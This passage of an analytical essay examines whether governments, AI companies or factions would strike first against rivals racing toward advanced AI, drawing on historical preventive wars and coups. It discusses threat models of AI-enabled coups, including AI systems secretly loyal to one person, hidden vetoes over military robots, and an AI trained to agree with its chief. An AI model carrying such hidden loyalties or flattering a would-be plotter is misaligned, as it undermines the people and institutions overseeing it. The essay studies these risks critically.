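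This is one man's opinion, and he says he isn't confident in it. Amodei hasn't changed his view in the same way. He says his "race to the top" means showing that careful methods work so that others copy them, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he also says this approach works better for the company in the lead, and he still thinks democracies must build powerful AI before authoritarian states do.

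### No public sign of a plan

No public evidence shows anyone at an AI company, or in the American government, planning to seize power with AI. People have cited the fears described here as reasons to race, to restrict China and to ask for rules, and OpenAI's founders cited theirs as a reason to control a company. The lack of public evidence proves little about private intentions, because the founders' 2017 emails became public only about seven years later, after a bitter falling-out, and anyone planning a coup would be more careful than the founders were.

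Davidson, who has thought about such plots as much as anyone, told the podcast that he would be "very surprised" if anyone were planning one. Nathan Labenz, who introduced the interview, took this to include the leading AI companies. Davidson still puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup within 30 years at about 10%, compared with perhaps 2% without AI. He expects people to seize power step by step. Someone wants to lead the most important project, then wants to stop others from spoiling or misusing it, and keeps protecting his position until he has complete control. Davidson doubts that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin think of themselves as the bad guys.

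Secret loyalty can begin in the same gradual way. According to Davidson, a chief executive may at first want his systems only to refuse government orders he disapproves of. But once those systems design and run the army's robots, whoever holds this veto can command the army.

In its quarrel with the Pentagon, Anthropic also refused uses it thought wrong, but it stated its conditions openly, so the Pentagon could argue with them or find another supplier. A hidden veto would leave officials believing they were in command until one of their orders wasn't carried out.

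## Would governments attack to stop a rival from getting advanced AI first?

Bessent and Amodei both treat China as a rival that America must not lose to. If China's leaders think the same about America, either government might decide to attack the other's AI industry rather than wait. Governments have feared their rivals for much longer than AI companies have, and some of that history is reassuring.

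In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined the 67 wars on a standard list of interstate wars that starts in 1816. He counted a war as preemptive if the attacker struck mainly because it expected to be attacked soon. Only three qualified: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967.

Reiter's explanation is largely political. A state that fires first looks like the aggressor and can lose allies, and leaders often decide that this outweighs the military benefit. In October 1973, Israel's government learnt hours in advance that Egypt and Syria were about to attack, but chose not to strike first, partly because it feared losing American support.

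Three wars out of 67 is less than 5%, but that isn't the chance that a frightened government will attack. To estimate that chance, Reiter would have needed to count every time leaders feared an imminent attack, including the times they held back and no war followed. His count also leaves out purely preventive wars, which A. J. P. Taylor thought were common among the great powers.

### Two decisions about the bomb

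Prevention is the closer comparison for AI, because governments mostly fear what a rival will be able to do in a few years. After 1945, the United States faced the choice of whether to attack the Soviet Union preventively. It had the only atomic bombs until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, and could expect its advantage to shrink from then on.

Some Americans thought their country should attack the Soviet Union while it could. In 1950 the head of the Air War College, Major General Orvil Anderson, told a newspaper that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases in a week if ordered to. The Air Force suspended him. That April, NSC-68, a secret policy review, had estimated that the Soviet Union would have about 200 atomic bombs by the middle of 1954. It still rejected a preventive attack, because bombing alone probably wouldn't make the Soviet government surrender, Soviet armies could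 overrun most of Europe and Asia, and many Americans would find the idea repugnant.

*Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper in the US Defense Department's files, concludes that the advocates of preventive war never got a serious hearing. It gives several reasons and puts most weight on America's moral aversion to starting wars. This aversion is hard to separate from the practical reasons in NSC-68, since nobody can know how Americans would have felt about an attack that was sure to work. The paper also notes that the United States built the bomb in a race against a supposed Nazi project. Fear of a rival drove that race, but it did not lead the country to attack four years later.

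On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. The UN Security Council condemned the raid unanimously, with the United States voting in favour. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor, but it began enriching uranium in secret, and after the Gulf War of 1991 inspectors found a nuclear programme far larger than most outsiders had suspected. Historians still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or persuaded Saddam Hussein to pursue one seriously. *Historical Trends on Preemption* calls the lessons of Osirak and the Cuban missile crisis "confusing and contradictory" on how far the world tolerates preemption.

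An attack that only delays a rival is worth much less than the simple rule for preventive war suggests. That rule assumes that the winner keeps what it wins. If the rival recovers, the attacker has suffered the losses of a fight and must still face a stronger opponent later, probably one that hides its work better. Osirak was also an easier target than a modern AI industry would be. It was a single site in a country that was already fighting Iran and had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

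### Threatening sabotage to keep the peace

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think governments will attack AI projects if they are frightened enough, and that this could prevent a war. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI when the three published *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

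Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival whether or not the rival can control it. A rival in control might dominate other countries as the conquistadors dominated the Aztecs, and a rival that lost control would endanger everyone. They conclude that a great power would sabotage another's bid for dominance, either covertly or by force. If every government knows this, none of them should make the bid. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe that the great powers are already in this position because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

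Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised several objections in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a reply from RAND, and Mazarr repeats them in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible. Spies probably couldn't establish a rival's progress with enough confidence to justify a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. A side that reached superintelligence before being attacked could prevent the attack, so the threat may encourage speed more than restraint. The three researchers thought the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

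Even fairly accurate intelligence could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose there is a 10% chance at any given moment that a rival is about to reach superintelligence, and that a government's spies would raise the alarm in 80% of real cases and 20% of harmless ones. In 1,000 such moments, they would raise 260 alarms, of which only 80 would be real. A government that attacked on every alarm would be wrong more than two-thirds of the time, and its rival, knowing this, would have reason to fear an attack whatever it did.

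Mazarr also thinks the comparison with the Cold War is backwards. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could destroy the other's weapons in a first strike. MAIM relies on both sides being able to strike first, and on each believing that the other will.

Hendrycks and a co-author, Adam Khoja, later replied to their critics. Patell and Guest quote their claim that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them" and object that Hendrycks and Khoja never consider whether a state could build that trust deliberately.

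The threat might still work if sabotage didn't have to destroy an industry. Covertly interfering with one leading project would take far less than hundreds of missile strikes, and it might not start a war. But a setback of a few weeks would hardly force the project to give up its bid.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a reply from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines whether China would recognise the danger in advance. China has skilled spies, and American AI projects probably aren't secure enough to keep them out. However, influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that large language models, today's kind of AI, will lead to superintelligence, which makes an early attack less likely. If the sceptics are wrong, China's leaders might discover the danger late and have to decide in a hurry.

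### What leaders would have to believe

Burdette and Demelash (2025) try to work out what would make a government attack in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Clark (2025), one of Anthropic's founders, quotes their four variables in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*. Three of them correspond roughly to terms in the rule for preventive war given earlier.

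They conclude that the expected shift in power matters most. An attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect this to happen fast and to give whoever builds it first a lasting lead. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that is behind can expect to catch up.

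The decision would also depend on whether leaders believed that force could stop the rival, and the Osirak strike shows how hard that can be to judge even afterwards. They would also weigh the risks, the worst of which is escalation, since an attack makes little sense if it starts a general war that brings the ruin it was meant to avoid.

Finally, the decision to attack depends partly on whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The simple rule for preventive war assumes that a stronger rival will press its advantage, but a government that expected its rival to leave it alone would have no reason to attack, however large the shift in power. Burdette and Demelash also count excessive demands from a stronger rival as conflict, so leaders might attack without expecting an invasion, as in Fearon's account.

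*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* analyses three scenarios and concludes, as its earlier version did, that the probability of war over AI is low in absolute terms. Patell and Guest place this work at the low extreme of opinion on the danger, and Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high extreme.

The two groups also disagree about who would attack. In the MAIM scenario, the state that is behind sabotages the leader. Burdette and Demelash think a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop another state from getting one. A state with a monopoly might expect its own AI to make the attack succeed and to protect it from retaliation. Like the leader in the earlier table, it would attack because its advantage won't last. If Burdette and Demelash are right, a long American lead would make a Chinese attack less likely than the MAIM scenario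 suggests, but Washington might be tempted to attack as China caught up.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use similar reasoning to argue against racing. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. But if both assumptions are true, China's leaders would see that an American victory could threaten their survival, and attacking the American project starts to look rational. The argument doesn't prove that China would attack, but it makes it hard to believe both that superintelligence would be decisive and that racing to build it is safe.

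Clark points out that warning governments about AI can backfire, because officials who better understand how powerful it might become are more likely to consider war over it. He still seems to think people should speak openly. Anthropic, which he helped found, publishes many such warnings.

### Whether AI would cancel nuclear deterrence

Much of this fear depends on the idea that a country with AGI could defeat one without it. Fearon, whose theory of preventive war appeared earlier, doubts this when the country without AGI has nuclear weapons. He makes the case in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania.

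Fearon points to North Korea, which has 7% of America's population, 2% of China's and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, a country like that would have been helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. Today invading it is too dangerous, because even a defeated North Korea could destroy cities. He compares war before 1945 to wrestling, in which the stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of catastrophe, so the side that cares more can hold out against a stronger opponent.

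To end nuclear deterrence, a state with AGI would need to destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons in one attack or block nearly all of them in flight. A disarming attack has to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons at about the same time, and nobody can rehearse it. If it depended on 1,000 independent steps that each had a 99.9% chance of working, all of them would work only about 37% of the time. At 99.99% per step, the attack would still fail about one time in ten, and a single failure might lead to the destruction of several cities.

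Fearon also expects rivals to respond to any progress towards perfect defence by developing weapons that can get around it. Russia did this when it worried about American missile defences, and its new weapons included a nuclear-powered torpedo. Fearon accepts that the resulting arms race could be dangerous, and that reciprocal fear could arise in a severe crisis.

If Fearon is right, the loser of the AI race might be poorer and weaker, but a nuclear-armed loser wouldn't face conquest. In the terms used earlier, being struck first would be far less disastrous than the argument for seizure assumes, so a government could wait through more uncertainty. Countries without nuclear weapons wouldn't have this protection. Fearon thinks AGI could help a state seize territory that its opponent cares less about, and he discusses a Chinese attack on Taiwan.

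His argument also doesn't cover every power AI could conceivably have. If AI could control the minds of a country's leaders, he isn't sure what anyone could do. But he thinks anybody who takes such godlike powers seriously should not want to race for them, because nobody could trust even their own government with them. He cites Forethought's work on AI-enabled coups in support.

Karl Mueller of RAND, who co-wrote the reply to MAIM, has an essay in the same collection which implies that a war could happen even if Fearon is right about the technology. Mueller argues that what leaders believe about AGI matters more than how close it is or what it would really do. Japan's leaders started a disastrous war with the United States in 1941 because the alternative looked intolerable to them. Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat in the race to AGI might feel much the same. *The AGI Rideout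 Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also treats the expectation of a lasting first-mover advantage as a source of the danger.

That belief can lead to an attack only if a government holds it, and China's may not. Mueller himself suggests that China's leaders might be content to let the Americans develop AGI first, then copy what they can and use it better. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that belonged to a private company. Mazarr, writing early in 2026, found that Chinese experts mostly saw the competition as gradual, with no approaching moment of defeat. The Center for a New American Security (2026), a Washington think tank, also sees better prospects for diplomacy. It reports that American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks.

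The beliefs could change quickly, though, and outsiders can mistake who is behind a project. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military experts' reactions to AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. The experts treated a company's achievement as a sign of American state power. Other countries may see an American lab as a military target even if it says it has nothing to do with the armed forces.

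### Whether speed helps

Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, disagree about whether the world would be safer if AGI arrived sooner.

Kreps believes that the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, when each country is unsure what the others have and what they intend. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other and had crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Progress in AI is harder to measure than a missile arsenal because it takes place in data, code and private computers, so a shorter period of uncertainty would be safer. She also hopes that AGI could help leaders foresee how an opponent would interpret a threat or a sanction.

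Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, thinks speed makes the situation dangerous. Companies already cut corners on safety because they are racing, and the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allow them to relax their safeguards if competitors do. The Cold War became fairly stable only after years of diplomacy and new ideas about deterrence, whereas a lead in AI can change hands within weeks or months. A government that thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons could feel it had to strike at once, even on incomplete information. Brundage calls this preemptive war, although by the definitions used here it is mostly prevention, since the feared attack might be years away. He also worries about a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides respond to each other and cause great harm before humans can intervene.

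The two essays rely on different forecasts. Kreps thought full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected computers to do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Progress since then, including the growth in time horizons that METR measured, has been much closer to Brundage's forecast.

Kreps's case depends more on openness than on speed. She assumes that governments and companies can follow each other's progress through published tests, the size of computing clusters and similar signs. If they can't, a faster race gives everyone less time to correct mistakes. She concedes that openness is a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that reveals its progress to a secretive rival may end up worse off. Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment suggest that even an American company with a reputation for caring about safety has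 trouble being open.

### Rehearsing the decision

RAND has used its Day After AGI exercises to try to learn how officials might reason in such a crisis. Participants play members of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president. They face a scenario that is both an urgent threat to national security and a sign that AI is about to transform the world. Someone playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion, and the players consider options from their imaginary staffs and agree on a recommendation for the president. The scenarios include Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times.

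Exercises like these can reveal which questions people ask first and which options they forget, but they are a poor guide to how often a real government would attack. Four runs are too few to estimate a rate, and the players face no real consequences for their choices, which they make from options written by someone else. Because all the players act as American officials, the exercises can't show how two frightened governments would react to each other. Girven, who writes about the series for RAND, calls the field "still largely speculative" and presents the exercises as a way to get some feedback into it.

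### Rivals inside one country

Mueller notes that most of his points about deterring preventive attacks also apply to AI companies attacking their commercial rivals. Brundage makes a similar comparison, since AI companies often view each other with suspicion and some define themselves by their opposition to the others. But the reasons states rarely strike first change when the rivals are under the same government.

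The political consequences Reiter describes would be much worse for an attack at home. The Security Council condemned Israel's raid on Osirak, whereas an executive who attacked a competitor's laboratory would be committing a serious crime, as would any employee who helped. The competitor could call the police or go to court. A government that fears a domestic laboratory doesn't need to attack it, because it can use laws and orders, as the Commerce Department did in June.

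Companies and factions, however, have no equivalent of Fearon's nuclear guarantee. A nuclear state that loses the AI race can still deter conquest, but a company that loses has only the law to protect it. The law usually protects companies well, but someone who seized the state would control the courts and the army. They would also control the state's nuclear weapons, which would deter foreign governments from intervening by force, much as North Korea's weapons protect its ruling family.

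## Have coups been launched to forestall a rival's coup?

Rival AI companies and factions usually operate under one government, so past coups resemble their situation more closely than wars between states do. People who seize power often say that someone else was about to seize it. In a few cases, enough evidence survives to check whether that was true.

### Indonesia, 1965

In the early hours of 1 October 1965, soldiers who called themselves the 30 September Movement raided the homes of seven Indonesian army generals. They killed six, and one escaped. The Movement announced on the radio that it was protecting President Sukarno from a "Council of Generals", which it said was planning a coup around Armed Forces Day on 5 October.

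This accusation had no clear origin, according to *Professional Blindness and Missing the Mark*, a study of the plotters' testimony. A group of generals did meet to advise on promotions, and the army's commander had explained this to Sukarno earlier that year. At his trial in 1966, the Movement's leader, Lieutenant Colonel Untung, admitted that he had received only statements about the supposed coup. An air force major who took part testified that other plotters also thought they had no solid evidence. *Professional Blindness and Missing the Mark* points out that the plotters could hardly present captive generals to Sukarno and then admit that they had no proof.

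The army ran these trials and wanted convictions, so the testimony may be unreliable. The CIA's study *Indonesia-1965: The Coup That Backfired* has an appendix on how far to trust the army's interrogation reports. But a real plot by the generals would have been the defendants' best excuse, so their admission that they couldn't prove one is probably still useful evidence.

Even weak evidence, such as a rumour like this, could reasonably have frightened an officer in Indonesia in 1965. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2010, about half of them successful. That is very roughly one attempt per country every 20 years, or 5% a year. If a rumour is three times as likely to circulate when there is a plot as when there isn't, hearing it raises a 5% chance to about 14%. Indonesia in 1965 was much less stable than the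 average country, and someone who started at 30% would end up at 56%.

The army was frightened too. The Communist Party, the PKI, had about three million members, and there was talk of arming workers and peasants. Indonesia at Melbourne's *There's now clear proof that Soeharto orchestrated the 1965 killings* says that the army expected the party to try to seize power once soldiers lost their monopoly on weapons. Army leaders wanted a showdown while they were still the strongest armed force in the country. But Sukarno and the PKI were popular, so the army couldn't be seen to start a coup and hoped for an event that would make its own move look defensive.

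On the day of the kidnappings, the Movement announced that a Revolutionary Council would take over the state. It also abolished every military rank above lieutenant colonel, which gave every colonel and general a reason to oppose it. President Sukarno refused to endorse the Movement. General Suharto, who commanded the army's strategic reserve and wasn't on the kidnappers' list, won over or scared off its troops in central Jakarta and retook the radio station by evening.

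The historian John Roosa argues in *Pretext for Mass Murder* that a very small group planned the operation, including the party's leader and Sjam, who ran its secret contacts with army officers. Nearly all party members knew nothing about it. Suharto blamed the whole party, and over the following months soldiers and militias killed at least half a million people. Army records that the historian Jess Melvin later obtained in Aceh show commanders coordinating the killings there. Within six months Suharto had taken most of Sukarno's powers, and he ruled for three decades, so the Movement helped bring about the rule by generals that it had tried to prevent.

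Suharto, who gained most from the plot's failure, may have known about it in advance. *The United States and the Overthrow of Sukarno, 1965-1967* (1985) reports that one of the plotters, Latief, said in court in 1978 that he had visited Suharto the night before and told him of a movement to thwart the generals. Latief had a strong motive to implicate Suharto, whose government was trying him.

### The arrest of Beria, 1953

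After Stalin died in March 1953, Lavrenty Beria took charge of a merged ministry that controlled the Soviet police, the secret police and their troops. His men also guarded the Kremlin and the other leaders. On 26 June his colleagues, led by Nikita Khrushchev and the premier, Georgy Malenkov, had army officers arrest him during a meeting. The following week they told the party's Central Committee that he had been preparing to seize power.

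Beria had run Stalin's secret police and had the means to stage a coup, and his colleagues had seen what happened to people who lost earlier power struggles. But no clear evidence that he was planning a coup has come out of the Soviet archives. In his last months of freedom, Beria released more than a million prisoners and dropped a fabricated case against a group of mostly Jewish doctors. These reforms alarmed his colleagues partly because they might make him popular.

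In his notes for the June meeting, which Russian archivists published in the 1990s, Malenkov planned only to remove Beria as police minister and deputy premier and make him minister for the oil industry. The group chose to arrest him instead, understandably, since a demoted Beria would still have had friends throughout the police and a strong motive for revenge. Prosecutors then added charges that nobody now takes seriously, such as spying for Britain, and in December a closed court sentenced him and six associates to be shot.

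The fear of Beria looks real, even though many of the charges against him were false. His colleagues' next actions support this. They split the secret police from the ordinary police and put both more firmly under the party, so that none of them could inherit his power. Khrushchev soon outmanoeuvred Malenkov, but the losers of later struggles survived. The group that tried to remove Khrushchev in 1957 lost their posts, and when his colleagues removed him in 1964, he got a pension.

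Of the four cases, Beria's arrest offers the most support for striking first. The plotters succeeded and killed few people, and the country became less dangerous. But they were the lawful leadership and outnumbered Beria in the room, the government they preserved was a dictatorship, and nobody knows whether he would have struck.

### Chile's Plan Z, 1973

On 11 September 1973 Chile's armed forces overthrew Salvador Allende, the elected socialist president. The junta, led by General Augusto Pinochet, soon announced it had discovered Plan Z, a left-wing scheme to murder senior officers and opposition politicians during the national holidays later that month. In October it published the plan in a *White Book* to explain the coup to the world. Newspapers printed lists of the supposed intended victims in their areas, which led many officers and civilians to believe they had narrowly escaped being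 killed.

*CIA Activities in Chile*, a report the agency gave Congress in 2000, says the CIA believed Plan Z was "probably disinformation by the Junta". It also says that Chileans who had worked with the CIA helped to prepare the *White Book*, though not on its orders. In 1975, a Senate committee had already described their role. The CIA had spent years trying to weaken Allende and welcomed his fall, so it had little reason to discredit the junta's story unless it thought the story was false.

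Chile did have armed left-wing groups, and the fear of them was real. In August the lower house of Congress had voted 81 to 47 to accuse the government of breaking the constitution. But the armed groups were too weak to defeat the army, and the officers had been plotting for months before anyone mentioned Plan Z. According to his colleagues, Allende was about to announce a referendum to settle the conflict when the coup took place.

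After the coup, Pinochet's regime used Plan Z to tell soldiers that the people they were arresting had planned to kill them, which makes it easier to treat prisoners as enemies. Official commissions later counted more than 3,000 people whom the regime killed or made disappear, and Pinochet stayed in power until 1990.

### Martial law in South Korea, 2024

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television, saying that he had to root out "anti-state forces", as AFP's *Ex-South Korea leader Yoon gets life in prison for insurrection* (2026) reports. He blamed the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly and had impeached his officials, cut his budget and blocked his laws. He also cited suspicions of election fraud. Soldiers and police tried to seal off the Assembly, but enough members got in to vote against martial law within two and a half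 hours. Yoon's government lifted it about six hours after he declared it.

The Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office on 4 April 2025. *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, a translation of the verdict, gives the judges' reasons for rejecting his claim of a crisis. The Assembly had proposed 22 impeachments since he took office, but only two trials were under way when he declared martial law. The laws he objected to hadn't taken effect, because he had sent them back or withheld them. The budget he complained of hadn't passed, and the previous year's was still in force. He could have responded to all of these disputes with his ordinary constitutional powers. The judges also rejected his claim that martial law was only a warning, since he had ordered a commander to break down the Assembly's doors and drag out the people inside.

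In February 2026 a criminal court in Seoul sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. According to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*, the court asked whether he had used force to stop the Assembly from working, and didn't treat his motives or his sense of crisis as decisive. He has appealed, and prosecutors want the death penalty. The Korea Herald's *Appellate ruling for Yoon Suk Yeol's insurrection to be made* (Yoon Min-sik, 2026) reports that the appellate ruling is due on 26 January 2027.

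The best evidence of pretext comes from a separate case. On 4 December 2026 the Seoul High Court ruled that Yoon had approved drone flights into North Korea to provoke an attack and create the conditions for martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) dates the flights to around October 2024, two months before the declaration. The judges cut his sentence from 30 years to 23 and took a narrower view than the lower court of what counts as helping the enemy, but they called the attempt to provoke North Korea "highly reprehensible".

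The courts have not accepted every accusation. In July the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence against Yoon for bypassing Cabinet members, falsifying the martial law proclamation and using his guards to resist arrest (Kim, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026). In September, though, judges acquitted him of perjury and thought he had probably tried to meet the minimum legal requirements for martial law (The Korea Times, *Ex-President Yoon acquitted of perjury in appellate trial*, 2026). In November the Supreme Court overturned the 15-year sentence of his former prime minister, Han Duck-soo, and sent the case back (The Korea Times, *Top court overturns 15-year prison term for ex-PM Han over martial law*, 2026).

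### Why it matters who seems to be winning

Untung and Yoon both commanded soldiers, but both failed within a day. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* helps to explain why. Singh treats a coup as a coordination problem. Soldiers may dislike a government and still obey it because each expects the others to obey. A plotter has to change those expectations all at once.

On AXRP, Davidson describes how plotters do this. They take the radio station and announce that they have won, without exaggerating so much that nobody believes them. Or they call the senior commanders together, declare that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects. Each commander's silence is then evidence to the others that he supports the coup. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could win this way against a majority that prefers the old government but doesn't know it is a majority.

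Beria's colleagues moved against him inside one room, and by the time his troops found out, they had no leader left to defend. The Movement in Jakarta controlled the radio, but every senior officer learned from its broadcast that he was about to lose his rank. In Seoul, the Assembly's public vote gave soldiers reason to expect that other soldiers would stop. The Constitutional Court credited both the citizens who resisted and the soldiers and police who carried out their orders passively.

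Many soldiers who would refuse to overthrow a government would help to save one, so claiming that the other side is about to strike also helps plotters recruit them.

Singh's account is also relevant to AI systems that might replace soldiers. Davidson suggests that 10% of them could be enough for a coup if they were secretly loyal to one person and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Those 90% would be like the silent commanders at the meeting, except that someone would have decided in advance, possibly with good intentions, that they would not act.

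### Rulers who push their rivals out

Rulers can also act against a feared coup by removing the people who might carry it out. Philip Roessler's article *The Enemy Within* (2011) explains why rulers in sub-Saharan Africa exclude whole ethnic groups from government even though doing so makes civil war more likely. The explanation is a commitment problem like Fearon's. Where several factions share control of the army, none can be sure that the others won't use their soldiers to seize power, so the ruler pushes his rivals out before they can. This makes it harder for them to stage a coup but gives them a reason to rebel from outside the capital.

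Some invented numbers show why a ruler might still exclude his rivals from government. Suppose that rivals inside the government attempt a coup in 10% of years and half of their attempts succeed, so the ruler has a 5% chance of losing power each year. If he excludes them, coup attempts fall to 2% a year, but there is a 10% chance each year of a civil war, which he loses one time in five. His chance of losing power falls to 3% a year, 1% from coups and 2% from war. The country, however, now faces a lower risk of coups, which often kill few people, and a higher risk of civil war.

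A ruler who moves against suspected plotters can still lose power to them, as happened in Chad. In April 1989 President Hissène Habré accused three of his closest allies of plotting against him. One of them, the former army commander Idriss Déby, escaped to Sudan, raised a force there, took the capital in December 1990 and ruled for 30 years. Whether or not Déby had been planning a coup, the accusation gave him far more reason to overthrow Habré.

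Jun Koga Sudduth's *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (2017) argues that dictators tend to purge their colleagues when they have less reason to fear them. A purge can provoke the coup it is meant to prevent, so a dictator does better to wait until his rivals are too weak to respond. That is often soon after he has taken power in a coup himself, and the paper's data on purges fit this pattern. Saddam Hussein is a well-known example of a new leader who purged rivals quickly. In July 1979, six days after becoming president of Iraq, he announced that he had discovered a plot backed by Syria, and a special court condemned 22 senior party members to death.

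Sudduth's argument makes the timing of a purge harder to interpret. Whether a dictator acts from fear or greed, he would wait until it is safe to strike, so the timing shows when he felt strong but is weak evidence of how much danger he was in.

The two studies are about different questions, and neither measures how often the rival was really planning a coup. Roessler's evidence comes from states with weak institutions, where people who lose office may be killed. Someone pushed out of an American AI company would probably start another one, as Musk did.

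### Telling fear from pretext

The tests of sincerity applied to Reeves earlier are harder to apply to real plotters. Plan Z is weak evidence of an earlier fear, because the junta published it a month after the coup. But plotters may have had real fears without recording them. Beria's colleagues could hardly write down their fears when his men guarded their homes and could listen to their telephones. A plotter can also create a record in advance, as Yoon did if the High Court is right about the drones. The best evidence comes from someone who saw the threat firsthand and had nothing to gain from the seizure.

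Malenkov at least considered a milder step, moving Beria to the oil industry. Yoon had already been vetoing bills, and it was working. A plotter can always say that a smaller step would have warned the rival, and sometimes this is true, so it helps to ask what the rival could have done with the warning. Beria could have had all the plotters arrested, while South Korea's opposition could have held another vote.

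It also helps to compare the stated threat with the people the plotters went after. Yoon spoke of anti-state forces, but his defence minister had an intelligence commander trace 14 people, including the Assembly's speaker and the party leaders. Soldiers also entered the election commission without a warrant. The Movement in Indonesia did seize the generals it accused, but it then announced a new government, which it didn't need to do to protect Sukarno.

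Giving power back is the hardest evidence of sincerity to fake, because it requires the greatest sacrifice. Beria's colleagues broke up his ministry, while Pinochet kept his emergency powers long after anyone could have believed in Plan Z. But a sincere plotter may also keep power because he fears prison, like the AI project leaders in Kokotajlo's example.

None of this settles whether the plotter was right to act. A plotter who sincerely regards an elected parliament as the enemy may be more dangerous than one who is pretending. Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026) reports that the criminal court took Yoon's repeated claim that he had to warn the nation about the Assembly's "anti-state" acts as proof that he meant to paralyse it.

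A plotter may not know whether he is acting out of fear or using it as a pretext. The Constitutional Court accepted that Yoon "must have felt a great sense of responsibility" to overcome what he saw as paralysis, and the judges in the drone case found that he had tried to provoke a foreign attack. Both findings can be true, because he may have been so sure of the danger at home that inventing one abroad seemed unimportant. The AI company chief in the AI Futures scenario had similarly mixed motives.

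Joining a plot also gives an officer more to fear. He may have joined because of a vague rumour, but now he could be arrested for conspiracy, and discovery becomes more likely every day he waits. By the time he acts he really is in danger, mostly because of his own plot, and he can easily mistake this for confirmation that he was right about his enemies.

His information may be bad too, because conspirators can't ask around. In Roosa's account, the Indonesian officers relied largely on Sjam to learn what the Communist leadership wanted, and the leadership relied largely on him to learn what the officers could do. Sjam was eager to go ahead, and both sides seem to have taken confidence from him. An AI company chief who consulted only a few loyal colleagues, or an AI system trained to agree with him, would have much the same problem. He could ask himself what news would make him call the plan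 off. If he can't think of any, he is probably no longer acting because of what the rival intends.

### The coups that never happened

Nobody can count how often a preemptive coup prevented a rival's coup, because a forestalled coup leaves no record of its own. Once Beria was under arrest, nobody could tell whether he would otherwise have struck in July or done nothing.

The surviving records can also make striking first look wiser than it was. Suppose that leaders hear of 100 plots against them, of which 20 are real, and strike first in half of the cases without being able to tell which are which. Only 10 of the 50 plots they crush are real, but they announce each time that they have saved the country. In the other 50 cases they wait. Ten of those plots are real and lead to coup attempts, which people remember. The other 40 are false, so nothing happens and no one writes about them. A reader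 of this history would find 50 coups that leaders had apparently prevented and 10 that they had failed to prevent, and would conclude that waiting is foolish, although it was the right choice in 40 of the 50 cases where leaders waited.

The winners of a coup also write much of its justification. The alleged Communist plot became a key part of Suharto's national mythology, according to the Publishers Weekly review of Roosa's *Pretext for Mass Murder*. For years his government had television stations show a film about the plot every 30 September. The losers' account came mostly from trials the army controlled. In Chile, the junta's account was the official one until the dictatorship ended.

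South Korea is unusual because the attempt failed quickly and the courts kept working. Judges could question generals, and the public could hear what orders Yoon had given. If he had succeeded, the drone flights might have remained secret, and any North Korean response might have been recorded as the reason for martial law. Even with the evidence public, Verfassungsblog reports, the leader of Yoon's party still endorsed his reasons for declaring martial law after the life sentence, and accused the opposition of having run a "parliamentary dictatorship".

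## Is striking first the better choice for the head of an AI company?

Untung and Yoon both failed within a day and would have done better to wait. Striking first might be the better choice for the head of an AI company who fears a rival, but only if the chance of success is high enough. How high depends on how likely the rival is to take power and how bad its rule would be.

The fairest way to test the company head's reasoning is to use his own values. Suppose he gives 100 points to a future in which nobody seizes power and many people go on sharing it. He gives his own rule 90, because he trusts himself, and his rival's rule 10. A failed attempt gets 0, because it could start a fight, ruin his company and hand power to the people he feared, as the failed movement in Jakarta handed power to Suharto.

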